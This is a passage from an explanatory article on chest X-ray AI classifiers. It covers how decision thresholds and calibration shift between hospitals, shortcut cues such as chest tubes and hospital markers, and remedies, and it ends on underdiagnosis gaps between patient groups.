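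Both models still ranked X-rays well at the new hospitals. On the eight findings that the NIH and Stanford labels share, the DenseNet's mean AUROC was 0.857 at the NIH and 0.824 at Stanford. On the ten findings shared with the Hanoi labels, it rose from 0.829 at the NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi, probably because the Hanoi panel's labels contained fewer errors. The transformer's AUROC also fell at Stanford and rose in Hanoi. Sensitivity changed far more than AUROC, increasing in some cases and decreasing in others.

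| Model and finding | New hospital | Sensitivity at the NIH | Sensitivity at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, oedema | Stanford | 0.424 | 0.008 |
| DenseNet, cardiomegaly | Stanford | 0.409 | 0.136 |
| Transformer, atelectasis | Stanford | 0.495 | 0.700 |
| Transformer, fibrosis | Hanoi | 0.202 | 0.447 |

The DenseNet flagged one of the 121 Stanford images with oedema, and the transformer flagged none. Yet the DenseNet's AUROC for oedema at Stanford was 0.83. If its scores for images with and without oedema follow normal distributions of equal width, a better threshold would have given a sensitivity and specificity of about 75% each.

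In the published counts, pooled across all findings, the DenseNet caught 46% of the positive findings at the NIH, 30% at Stanford and 34% in Hanoi. Part of this decline reflects a different mix of findings, but it shows that a hospital can get a higher mean AUROC and still miss more disease. As in the worked example, precision rose, from 0.358 at the NIH to 0.529 at Stanford. Disease was also more common in the Stanford images, which raises precision by itself.

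### Thresholds can fail in either direction

Rafferty and Rajan also chose thresholds by F1 and applied them unchanged to other datasets, but most of their networks flagged too many images. When the seven networks trained on CheXpert were tested on MIMIC-CXR, sensitivity was between 0.89 and 0.93 and specificity between 0.21 and 0.32. Rafferty and Rajan attribute this to miscalibration. But these networks also ranked the MIMIC-CXR images poorly, so a new threshold could have reduced false alarms only by missing many more cases.

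Performance fell less for a commercial system in Thailand. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which was trained on images from one Bangkok hospital and tested on 5,992 images from 13 hospitals across the country. Three of the six authors work for the company that developed it. Mean AUROC fell only from 0.994 to 0.970, but mean sensitivity fell from 92% to 82%. For atelectasis, sensitivity fell from 91% to 67%, although AUROC was still 0.983.

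Chamveha and colleagues conclude that the threshold was in the wrong place and that the system separated sick from healthy patients about as well as before. Their results contradict the second conclusion. A misplaced threshold lowers either sensitivity or specificity and raises the other, but both fell for all nine findings. For atelectasis, the share of image pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.2% to 1.7%, an increase that is easy to overlook because both AUROCs are close to 1. A new threshold would probably have recovered much of the lost sensitivity, but it would have lowered specificity further.

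Some thresholds transfer well. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task Using Chest X-ray* (2022) describes a classifier with a fixed threshold of 0.7. Across four test sets, its sensitivity stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 and its specificity between 0.91 and 0.95. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a published threshold will fail, and it needs local data to predict the direction of any error.

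### Prevalence, image appearance and label definitions

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) distinguishes several ways in which a new hospital's data can differ. The disease may be more or less common. The images may look different because of the equipment or because the disease is more or less severe. The people who label the images may define the finding differently. These changes affect a fixed threshold in different ways.

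A change in prevalence alone cannot alter sensitivity or specificity. Sensitivity depends only on images with the finding, and having more of them doesn't change the share that score above the threshold. Oedema was much more common in the Stanford images (17%) than in the NIH test set (2%), but this can't explain why the DenseNet missed nearly all of it. The difference in prevalence does help explain why the NIH threshold was a poor choice for Stanford, since choosing a threshold by F1 tends to give a strict one when a finding is rare.

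A change in image appearance can move the scores, as in the worked example. About 38% of the NIH test images were AP views, compared with 84% of the Stanford images for which the view was recorded. This difference might have lowered the oedema scores. It is a less obvious explanation for the cardiomegaly scores, because the heart looks larger in an AP view and the network should, if anything, have flagged more images.

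Label definitions may explain more of the change for cardiomegaly. It is labeled in 2.5% of the NIH test images, while the Stanford panels marked it in 31% of theirs. Stanford's patients may have been sicker, but the panels may also have recorded slightly enlarged hearts that radiologists leave out of routine reports. Counting these mild cases as positive would lower the measured sensitivity even if the network's scores stayed the same. Nobody has separated these causes for the Stanford images. Doing so would require the same radiologists to label images from both hospitals, ideally matched by view.

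Each problem needs a different remedy. A formula can correct for a difference in prevalence. A consistent shift in the scores calls for a new threshold or recalibration. A changed label definition has no simple correction, because the hospital must first decide which definition to use.

### Correcting for a change in prevalence

By Bayes' theorem, the log odds that an image shows a finding are the sum of two terms. One is the log of the prior odds, p / (1 − p), where p is the prevalence. The other measures how much more typical the image is of patients with the finding than of patients without it. If only the prevalence changes, the second term stays the same, so

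new logit = old logit + ln[p_new / (1 − p_new)] − ln[p_old / (1 − p_old)].

A network calibrated to CheXpert, where the prevalence of effusion is 40%, overestimates the probability of effusion in VinDr-CXR, where the prevalence is 4%. The lower prevalence divides the odds of effusion at any given score by 16. A score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, then corresponds to a probability of 0.36, and a score of 0.5 corresponds to 0.06.

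The correction adds the same amount to every logit, so the AUROC doesn't change. If the threshold on the corrected probability stays at 0.5, the software flags fewer images, which lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. That is the right result for a hospital that chose 0.5 because it considers misses and false alarms equally harmful. A hospital that wants to keep its original sensitivity and specificity can leave the threshold on the uncorrected score unchanged.

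Godau and colleagues tested a related method on 30 medical image classification tasks, including some with X-rays. They trained and calibrated the networks, then drew test sets in which the largest class was up to ten times as common as the smallest. Thresholds tuned on the original data no longer gave the best results. Correcting the scores using the new prevalences kept calibration errors close to zero and reduced losses from wrong decisions by 25% on average compared with uncorrected scores. The correction still worked when the prevalence estimates were slightly wrong. But the conditions were favourable because each test set came from the same source as its training data, so only the prevalence had changed, as the formula assumes.

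At a real hospital, the formula can fail for several reasons:

- The finding looks different, because of new equipment, more severe disease or more bedside images.
- Radiologists define the finding differently. The formula assumes that disease determines the image and the label, but a radiologist's label also depends on how the radiologist reads the image.
- Other diseases become more common. Images without an effusion are harder to recognise as such if more of them show pneumonia, and a correction for the prevalence of effusion ignores this.
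- The original scores are not calibrated probabilities. Class weights, for example, inflate the odds. Chapagai and colleagues used weights of up to eight, so someone would have to subtract up to 2.1 from the logits before correcting for prevalence.

The local prevalence must also be estimated from something other than the classifier's flags. In the worked example, 10% of images show the finding at both hospitals, but the share flagged falls from 23% to 4% at the new one. An administrator might conclude that the finding is rarer there and apply the correction, which would lower the logits further and cause even more misses.

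### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration adjusts a network's scores to match observed frequencies without changing its weights. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number, T. A T above 1 moves the probabilities towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. A logit of 0 stays at 0, so temperature scaling cannot correct a shift in all the scores.

In the worked example, if half the images have the finding, the correct log odds for an image with logit z are 2z at the original hospital and 2z + 3 at the new one. Temperature scaling with T = 0.5 supplies the factor of 2 but not the added 3. Affine scaling, which uses a multiplier and an added constant, can supply both. Fitting it to a new hospital normally requires labelled images from that hospital.

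Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, tested whether calibration at one hospital helps at another. They trained two networks on CheXpert, fitted temperatures for pneumothorax and effusion on 202 Stanford images, and applied those temperatures to MIMIC-CXR. The calibration error (the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) barely changed. For the ResNet-50's effusion scores, it was 0.181 both before and after scaling.

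Stanford's temperatures raised the average confidence in wrong predictions in all four combinations of network and finding, for example from 0.721 to 0.764. This was mathematically unavoidable because all the fitted temperatures were below 1, which makes every prediction more confident, right or wrong, without changing any decision at a threshold of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues present the rise as a safety problem, but the more useful result is that the temperatures did not correct the errors in Boston. More elaborate methods may not solve this. *MVC-Bench* (2026) compares seven calibration methods on models that combine images and text, and reports that the best methods on familiar data are often not the best after a change of dataset.

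Hospitals can sometimes correct a shift without labels. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, matched the distribution of scores from a new scanner to that from a reference scanner, so that a score at the 90th percentile on the new scanner takes the value of the 90th percentile on the reference scanner. They tested the method on mammograms and microscope images. On one mammography scanner, the correction raised Youden's J from 0.295 to 0.651, similar to the change from 0.30 to 0.68 in the worked example. About 250 unlabelled cases were enough. They also found that a simulated software update that sharpened the images was enough to upset the balance between sensitivity and specificity, so a threshold that works at installation can fail later.

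The method assumes that prevalence stays about the same. This is reasonable in breast screening, where between 1.8% and 2.5% of the images in the datasets were positive, but would be dangerous for chest X-rays. For example, the software might flag 43% of images at a reference hospital where 40% show an effusion. Matching the distributions would make it flag 43% at the new hospital too, even if only 4% of the images there showed an effusion. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that the method responds to changes in prevalence.

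### Choosing a new threshold from local images

The most direct remedy is to label a sample of local images and choose the threshold again, as Chapagai and colleagues recommend. Because the sample reflects local prevalence, image appearance and label definitions, the new threshold accounts for all three, but it cannot make the model better at scoring images with a finding above images without it.

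The hospital should test the new threshold on different images from those used to choose it. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026), a study of eye images, did this by randomly selecting 10% of each new dataset (48 to 102 images) and choosing the threshold with the highest Youden's J. It then compared the old and new thresholds on the other 90%, and repeated the random split 200 times. A sample this small might contain only one or two cases of a rare chest finding, so the hospital needs to plan its own sample size separately.

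### Inpatients and outpatients in Munich

One hospital may need more than one threshold. Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) worked with researchers from Siemens Healthineers to study a pre-commercial system at the Munich university hospital (*Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*). They estimated sensitivity on the 563 emergency images from the earlier Munich studies. They then ran the system on all 15,786 upright chest X-rays that the hospital took in 2018 to measure the alert rate, the share of images the system flagged.

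For each finding, the researchers lowered the threshold until gaining another percentage point of sensitivity would raise the alert rate by more than one point. They call this the lowest threshold that could still be justified. To check it, a radiologist read 200 inpatient and 200 outpatient images. The table compares the developer's default thresholds with those adjusted for each patient group.

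| Finding and patients | Default sensitivity | Default specificity | Default alert rate | Adjusted sensitivity | Adjusted specificity | Adjusted alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, outpatients | 47% | 98% | 11% | 87% | 69% | 44% |
| Effusion, inpatients | 76% | 89% | 41% | 94% | 66% | 59% |
| Consolidation, outpatients | 53% | 87% | 18% | 98% | 29% | 70% |
| Consolidation, inpatients | 59% | 85% | 34% | 83% | 59% | 57% |
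| Nodule, outpatients | 81% | 78% | 27% | 94% | 33% | 65% |
| Nodule, inpatients | 91% | 68% | 39% | 91% | 82% | 22% |

At the default threshold, the system caught 76% of effusions in inpatients and 47% in outpatients. The equipment and the reader were the same, so the likely reason is that inpatients had larger effusions. This is also a problem for the method, which assumes that sensitivity measured on the 563 emergency images applies to both groups.

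The best result was for nodules in inpatients, where a higher threshold cut the alert rate from 39% to 22% without lowering sensitivity. But only 11 of the 200 inpatient images showed a relevant nodule, so one more miss would have lowered sensitivity by nine percentage points. For outpatients, the adjusted thresholds flagged 70% of images for consolidation and 65% for nodules, which is more alerts than most radiologists would accept.

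Rudolph and colleagues say that their rule improves on Youden's J because it takes real-world prevalence into account. In fact, if the sensitivity estimates apply to the clinic's patients, the two rules are equivalent. With prevalence p, the alert rate is

p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Raising sensitivity by one percentage point adds p points to the alert rate through correct flags, where p is the prevalence as a fraction. The alert rate rises by more than one point in total only if the false-positive rate, 1 − specificity, also rises by more than one point. Youden's J starts to fall at that same threshold, whatever the prevalence. The different thresholds for inpatients and outpatients must therefore come from differences in their scores that prevalence does not explain. A rule based on prevalence and the harm of each mistake would probably give stricter thresholds for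 outpatients than this one did. Even so, plotting sensitivity against the alert rate is a practical way for a hospital to see how many extra alerts a lower threshold would bring.

### A commercial product at its default threshold

Some products give hospitals no scores to adjust. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested hChestXR, a product with European certification, at three hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria, using the manufacturer's threshold of 0.50 for all seven findings. All 940 patients had a CT scan within 14 days of the X-ray, or within two days for findings that change quickly. A finding counted as present if CT confirmed it and radiologists could also see it on the X-ray.

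| Finding | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Range of sensitivity across hospitals | Range of specificity across hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 91% | 98% | 58% | 85–100% | 97–99% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 98% | 48% | 88–100% | 96–100% |
| Pleural effusion | 84% | 87% | 63% | 69–91% | 81–95% |
| Nodule or mass | 77% | 89% | 43% | 58–83% | 83–94% |
| Consolidation or opacity | 77% | 82% | 49% | 43–86% | 73–92% |
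| Pulmonary oedema | 74% | 95% | 43% | 67–100% | 90–97% |
| Atelectasis | 64% | 91% | 56% | 56–68% | 81–100% |

The product made 540 correct flags and 487 false ones, or about 52 false flags per 100 examinations. This may overstate the problem, because a flag counted as false if its box was in the wrong place, or if CT showed the abnormality but the radiologists judged it invisible on the X-ray. But patients who need a CT scan are more likely to have disease, so precision could be lower in everyday use.

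For effusion, precision ranged from 14% at one hospital to 89% at another, and prevalence ranged from 4% to 33%. If sensitivity and specificity had been the same everywhere, the differences in prevalence alone would have made precision range from about 22% to 76%, so most of the variation in precision was predictable from prevalence. The differences in sensitivity are less certain because some hospitals had very few cases. The lowest sensitivity for consolidation, 43%, probably comes from a hospital with only 14 cases.

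Basar and colleagues received only a yes or no for each finding, without the underlying scores. They therefore could not calculate an AUROC, check calibration or find out whether another threshold would have worked better at any of the four hospitals. A hospital that runs X-Raydar or another open classifier has the scores and can choose its own thresholds.

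## Tubes, markers and other cues that stand in for disease

A new threshold cannot help if a network's scores depend on the wrong part of the image. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. On chest X-rays, the best-known example is the chest tube, which doctors insert to let air out of a pneumothorax so the lung can expand again. The tube is much easier to see than the thin edge of a partly collapsed lung.

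Li and colleagues compared encoders on a set of images in which tubes appear in 1,753 of the 2,379 with a pneumothorax and 266 of the 2,379 without one. Classifying these images only by whether they show a tube would give a sensitivity of 74%, a specificity of 89% and an AUROC of 0.81.

Training favours such a rule because the rule reduces the loss. A network that returned 0.5 for every image in this set would have an average loss of 0.69. If it learned only to detect tubes, it could return 0.87 for images with a tube and 0.23 for the rest, and the loss would fall to 0.47. Learning to recognise the edge of the lung would reduce the loss further, but only slightly for pneumothoraces with a tube, because the network would already return 0.87 for them.

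Testing on other patients from the same hospital would not expose the problem, because they received tubes for the same reason. In an emergency department, the rule would miss every patient with a new pneumothorax, because none of them has a tube yet.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

A network can also use the hospital an image came from as a shortcut, as Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on images from the NIH, from Mount Sinai in New York, or from both, and tested them externally on images from Indiana University's hospital network. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most of the Mount Sinai images were bedside X-rays of inpatients, and the labelling software there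 also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

The table gives the AUROCs for pneumonia.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. In nearly three-quarters of the image pairs used to calculate the combined AUROC, the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without came from the NIH, so a network can rank those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking images by hospital alone would give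 an AUROC of 0.861.

The combined network also had the highest score in Indiana, so pooling the data did not make it worse there. But the Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the confidence interval ran from 0.745 to 0.885. It is clearer that the combined internal test greatly overstated how well the network recognised pneumonia.

A separate network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 96% of the Indiana images. The metal markers that technicians use to show left and right were strong clues, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

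Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient images from its emergency department images with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers discovered only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. A shortcut can therefore exist within one hospital, even when the developers don't know that its images differ.

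To test whether networks use such cues, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from the NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. They kept the overall prevalence of pneumonia at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Prevalence at the NIH | Prevalence at Mount Sinai | AUROC, both hospitals together | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
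| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the label, the internal score rose and the score in Indiana fell. The internal rise is clear. The fall in Indiana appears in both directions but is less certain because there were few cases. Developers of pooled models such as X-Raydar and TorchXRayVision's DenseNet can check for this effect by calculating AUROC separately for each hospital.

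### COVID-19 classifiers

The same problem was extreme in some early COVID-19 datasets, which took all their COVID-19 images from one source and all the others from another. A network could get every label right by recognising the source. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and colleagues at the University of Washington reproduced this approach in 2021. According to the university's Allen School (2021), accuracy fell by half on images from other hospitals. Using heatmaps and computer-altered images, the researchers found that the networks relied on text markers, the corners of the image and the patient's position. Performance also dropped for networks trained on images from a single region, though the researchers had expected these networks to be less prone to the problem.

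However, a model that performs differently on images from different X-ray machines is not necessarily using a shortcut. Risman, Trelles and Denning (2021), in *Evaluation of multiple open-source deep learning models for detecting and grading COVID-19*, tested a classifier called COVID-Net on 129 images from Lima. Its AUROC was 0.74 on images from Agfa machines and 0.60 on those from Philips machines, according to the results section (the abstract reverses the two). They suggest that COVID-Net may have learned to associate Philips machines with the disease. But that would raise the scores of all Philips images, with or without COVID-19, and would not by itself change their ranking, which is what AUROC measures. With only 22 positive cases, the difference could also be due to chance.

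### Recognising a dataset and relying on it

Rafferty and Rajan trained a DenseNet-161 to tell which of four public datasets an image came from. It identified all the MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14 images, 99.9% of the PadChest images and 89.7% of the CheXpert images. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. They used only PA views, so the network could not rely on the difference between standing and bedside images. They attribute the result to scanners, image processing and text on the images. Differences between the patients may also have helped, since 63% of those in the PadChest subset were over 65, compared with 12% in ChestX-ray14.

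The result proves that the images contain information about their source, but not that a network uses this information to diagnose disease. Similarly, a network that can recognise a patient's ethnicity does not necessarily use it in diagnosis. Rafferty and Rajan trained each of their diagnostic networks on a single dataset, so recognising the source could not help predict the label. Those networks may have used cues that varied within a dataset, such as the scanner or department, but the source classifier did not test that. The experiment with five prevalence patterns is better evidence that networks use information about the source, because changing only the link between hospital and disease changed their performance.

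### Small pneumothoraces with and without a tube

Li and colleagues tested their networks on the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces by area. Of these 595 images, 457 showed a chest tube and 138 did not. The table gives the median sensitivity in each group with the encoder frozen and after fine-tuning.

| Encoder | Tube, frozen | Tube, fine-tuned | No tube, frozen | No tube, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
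| MedImageInsight | 0.967 | 0.964 | 0.500 | 0.720 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.500 | 0.469 |
| Ark+ | 0.939 | 0.922 | 0.483 | 0.586 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.935 | 0.944 | 0.517 | 0.379 |
| CheXagent | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.520 | 0.448 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.867 | 0.944 | 0.440 | 0.379 |
| DINOv2 | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.583 | 0.500 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.837 | 0.859 | 0.500 | 0.469 |
| SegFormer (from scratch) | – | 0.911 | – | 0.464 |

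With frozen encoders, the networks detected 84% to 97% of small pneumothoraces with a tube, but only 44% to 58% of those without one. Ark+ missed about half of the small pneumothoraces without a tube, despite an overall AUROC of 0.964. Fine-tuning significantly improved detection of these cases only for MedImageInsight and Ark+. For SigLIP2, it significantly improved sensitivity on images with a tube but not on those without, which is unsurprising because tubes were an equally good clue in the fine-tuning images.

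Li and colleagues describe the frozen encoders' results without a tube as no better than random guessing. A sensitivity of 50% alone cannot show that. It would be the result of flagging half of all images at random, but a network that rarely raised a false alarm could have the same sensitivity and still be useful. (The supplementary table calls the values AUROCs, for which 0.5 would indeed mean chance. But they match simple fractions of the roughly 28 images without a tube in each test fold, such as 18/25 and 14/29, so they are almost certainly sensitivities, as the main text says.)

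The outlining test suggests that the untreated pneumothoraces were not harder to see. All nine networks, after training or fine-tuning, traced small pneumothoraces slightly more accurately when there was no tube. SegFormer's Dice score, for example, was 0.308 without a tube and 0.248 with one. The large gap in sensitivity is therefore more likely to come from the tube, or something that usually accompanies it, than from the size or visibility of the pneumothorax.

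This kind of error is especially dangerous for patients. Someone with a chest tube has already been diagnosed and is being treated, but someone without one may have an unnoticed pneumothorax, which can become life-threatening if untreated. If a hospital used such a network to choose which X-rays radiologists read first, treated patients would move to the front of the queue and some untreated ones would wait. At one Munich hospital, reports on bedside X-rays that showed a pneumothorax took an average of an hour and a half to arrive, although an experienced radiologist needs only a minute or two to read one.

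### Tests that can reveal a shortcut

Testing a network at another hospital can reveal cues specific to one hospital, but it may miss a reliance on chest tubes. Doctors everywhere use these tubes to treat pneumothorax, so a network that relies on them can score well at a new hospital too. Zech and colleagues warned about this in 2018.

Researchers can instead divide the test images by whether the cue is present, but comparing AUROC between the two groups can miss a shortcut. A network that detected only tubes would give one score to every image with a tube and another to every image without one. Its AUROC would be 0.5 in both groups, so there would be no gap between them even though the network relied entirely on the shortcut. A more revealing test compares images of pneumothorax without a tube to normal images with one. The tube detector would score every normal image as more likely to show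 pneumothorax than every image that does show it.

In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) tested how tubes affected networks' results on 3,062 X-rays taken in Munich with patients lying down. When the pneumothorax images had tubes and the others did not, one of their experimental networks, called Algorithm 1, reached an AUROC of up to 0.856, depending on the size of the pneumothorax. When only the images without a pneumothorax had tubes, it could no longer tell the two groups apart. CheXNet also depended strongly on tubes. Rudolph and colleagues later also found that CheXNet performed better on X-rays taken lying down as the share of pneumothorax cases with a tube increased.

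The cue also has to be labelled correctly. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, tested MedCLIP, a model that learns from images and text, on NIH images. Its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.840 among images with tubes and 0.812 among those without. In an earlier study that they cite, by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a DenseNet-121 trained on NIH images scored 0.940 with tubes and 0.770 without. MedCLIP's small gap is weak evidence that it ignores tubes, partly because of the problem with within-group comparisons and partly because software had labelled the tubes on images without a pneumothorax. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images and found a tube on three that the software had marked as having none. The software may also mark tubes that are not there, since it reported them on 46% of the test images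 without a pneumothorax, compared with 11% in the sample of NIH images used by Li and colleagues, although the two samples were chosen differently.

Masking means covering part of the image and checking how the score changes. If a pneumothorax score stays high when the lungs are covered, or falls sharply when only the tube is covered, the network is probably using the tube. But tubes often cross the lung, so a mask can also hide the disease, and the unfamiliar patch may itself change the score. Covering the metal markers would also leave most clues to the hospital in place, since most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify the hospital.

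Researchers can also change one finding in an X-ray, leave the rest of the image intact, and check whether a network's scores for other findings change. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that edits real X-rays for this purpose. The results suggest that leading multi-label classifiers may use one finding as a shortcut for another. This is a particular risk when a network learns many findings together, because the same layers detect all of them and the labels often occur together. But the editing tool has also learned from existing images. If it adds a tube whenever it adds a pneumothorax, the test will be misleading, so someone needs to inspect the edited images.

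### Changing the training data

The simplest remedy is to choose training images in which the cue no longer predicts the disease. In the three-hospital study, making pneumonia equally common at the NIH and Mount Sinai almost eliminated the difference between the internal and external AUROCs (0.739 and 0.732). However, balancing the number of images with and without the disease does not always remove the cue. Half the images used by Li and colleagues showed a pneumothorax, but this did not weaken the link between pneumothorax and tubes. Balancing the tubes as well would have required more untreated pneumothoraces or more images with a tube and no pneumothorax, which were the rarest combinations.

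Changes to the training method can add to the benefit. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested several methods on three datasets, including CheXpert, where the task was to detect effusion and the unwanted cue was the patient's sex. In one approach, the network's embedding has two parts, one for the disease and one for the cue, and training minimises

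classification loss + λ × dependence between the two parts,

where λ sets how strongly to discourage the disease part from carrying information about the cue. The best models combined this separation with balanced sampling, and did better than balanced sampling alone. Both methods require developers to know the cue and label it in advance.

Another approach is to show the network where the disease is. Rueckel and colleagues, several of whom worked for Siemens Healthineers, trained a network they call Algorithm 2 on images in which annotators had outlined every pneumothorax. The table compares it with Algorithm 1, which had outlines for 47% of its positive images. All the AUROCs are for a pneumothorax on one side.

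| Network | All cases | Pneumothorax with a tube | Pneumothorax without a tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 0.726 | 0.767 | 0.601 |
| Algorithm 2 | 0.877 | 0.892 | 0.831 |

The gap between treated and untreated cases shrank from 0.166 to 0.061, and the network detected both kinds better. The improvement may partly reflect more varied training data, not just the outlines, because more than half of Algorithm 2's training images came from additional hospitals, including a small share from the Munich hospital that supplied the test images. Rueckel and colleagues suggest that outlines could also protect against cues nobody has identified. That is plausible, since the network must learn where the disease is, but they tested only tubes.

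### Correcting the scores afterwards

Users who cannot retrain the encoder can adjust the network's scores instead. If pneumothorax is more common among training images with a tube, a network trained in the usual way learns to give those images higher scores. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) treat this as a calibration problem and recalibrate the scores separately for images with and without a tube, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups. The method resembles the correction for prevalence described earlier, but it can change the AUROC because the two groups receive different corrections.

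They tested this on CheXpert images, using training data in which 75% of the pneumothorax images had a tube. One comparison used images where relying on the tube would give the right answer, and the other used images where it would give the wrong one.

| Method, applied to a DenseNet-121 | AUROC, tube points to the right answer | AUROC, tube points to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.995 | 0.226 |
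| Retraining only the last layer on balanced images | 0.806 | 0.452 |
| Penalising an embedding that reveals the tube | 0.691 | 0.675 |
| Recalibrating separately by tube status | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Recalibration made the network far better on the misleading images and much worse on the others. At a hospital where most patients with pneumothorax already have tubes, a correction that helps untreated patients might therefore lower the overall AUROC. The network had evidently learned something about pneumothorax besides the tube, since changing its scores could not otherwise have produced an AUROC of 0.73 on both sets.

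The correction can also go too far and leave the network doing better when the tube points to the wrong answer. With the frozen MedImageInsight encoder, it lowered the AUROC from 0.899 to 0.731 when the tube pointed to the right answer and raised it from 0.640 to 0.895 when the tube pointed to the wrong one.

These estimates are imprecise because the test set had only 100 images, 25 for each combination of tube and pneumothorax. The researchers also used software to label the tubes and discarded the images with uncertain labels. A hospital could not exclude those patients, and it would need to know whether each patient had a tube before correcting the score.

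A hospital that downloads a trained classifier can at least collect X-rays of pneumothorax taken before treatment and measure sensitivity on those alone. It needs enough of them for a reasonably precise estimate. If the network detected 35 of 50, its sensitivity would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 81%.

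## Differences in missed diagnoses between patient groups

A hospital can also measure sensitivity separately for women and men, for different ages or for different ethnic groups. A classifier with good average accuracy may miss disease much more often in some of these groups than in others. Researchers often measure this with the underdiagnosis rate:

underdiagnosis rate = sick patients whom the model calls free of findings / all sick patients in the group.

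Many label lists include "no finding" as a label. The underdiagnosis rate is the false-positive rate for that label, meaning the share of sick patients whom the model labels "no finding". For a single disease, the equivalent is the miss rate, 1 − sensitivity. The overdiagnosis rate is the share of healthy patients whom the model does not label "no finding". The underdiagnosis gap is the difference in underdiagnosis rate between two groups, or between the groups with the highest and lowest rates. If a model labels 30 of 100 sick women and 20 of 100 sick men "no finding", the gap is ten percentage points.

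### Sex, age, ethnicity and insurance in three US datasets

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and a combination of all three, which had 707,626 images. They focused on underdiagnosis because a patient wrongly called healthy may wait longer to see a doctor, while a patient given the wrong diagnosis still gets attention, and the error may be corrected. All three datasets include age and sex, but only MIMIC-CXR also includes ethnicity and insurance. The researchers used insurance as a rough guide to income, since many patients with Medicaid, a US public insurance programme, have low incomes.

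In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid. It was often higher still for patients in more than one of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, for example, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or insured through Medicaid. The patients under 20 were probably 18 or 19, since other researchers list no MIMIC-CXR patients under 18, so the poor results on children's X-rays described earlier are unlikely to explain their higher rate.

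Women and younger patients also had the highest rates of missed diagnoses in CheXpert and the combined dataset, but in ChestX-ray14 the highest rates were among men and patients over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. ChestX-ray14 comes from the NIH hospital, which admits only patients with illnesses its institutes are studying. The dataset's label list also covers fewer diseases, so "no finding" means something different, and the dataset includes few patients over 80. The insurance result may not apply to countries with other health systems, including the UK, where X-Raydar's training images come from.

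Later studies give a better idea of the size of the gaps. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, compared patients aged 18–40 with those aged 80–100 and found gaps of up to 30 percentage points. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a gap of about 20 points between women in the same two age ranges, in a model trained on images and text. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, divided MIMIC-CXR patients into eight groups by sex and ethnicity, and again by sex and age. For their baseline network, the gap between the best and worst groups was 26 points in the first grouping and 61 in the second.

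### Recognising race from an X-ray

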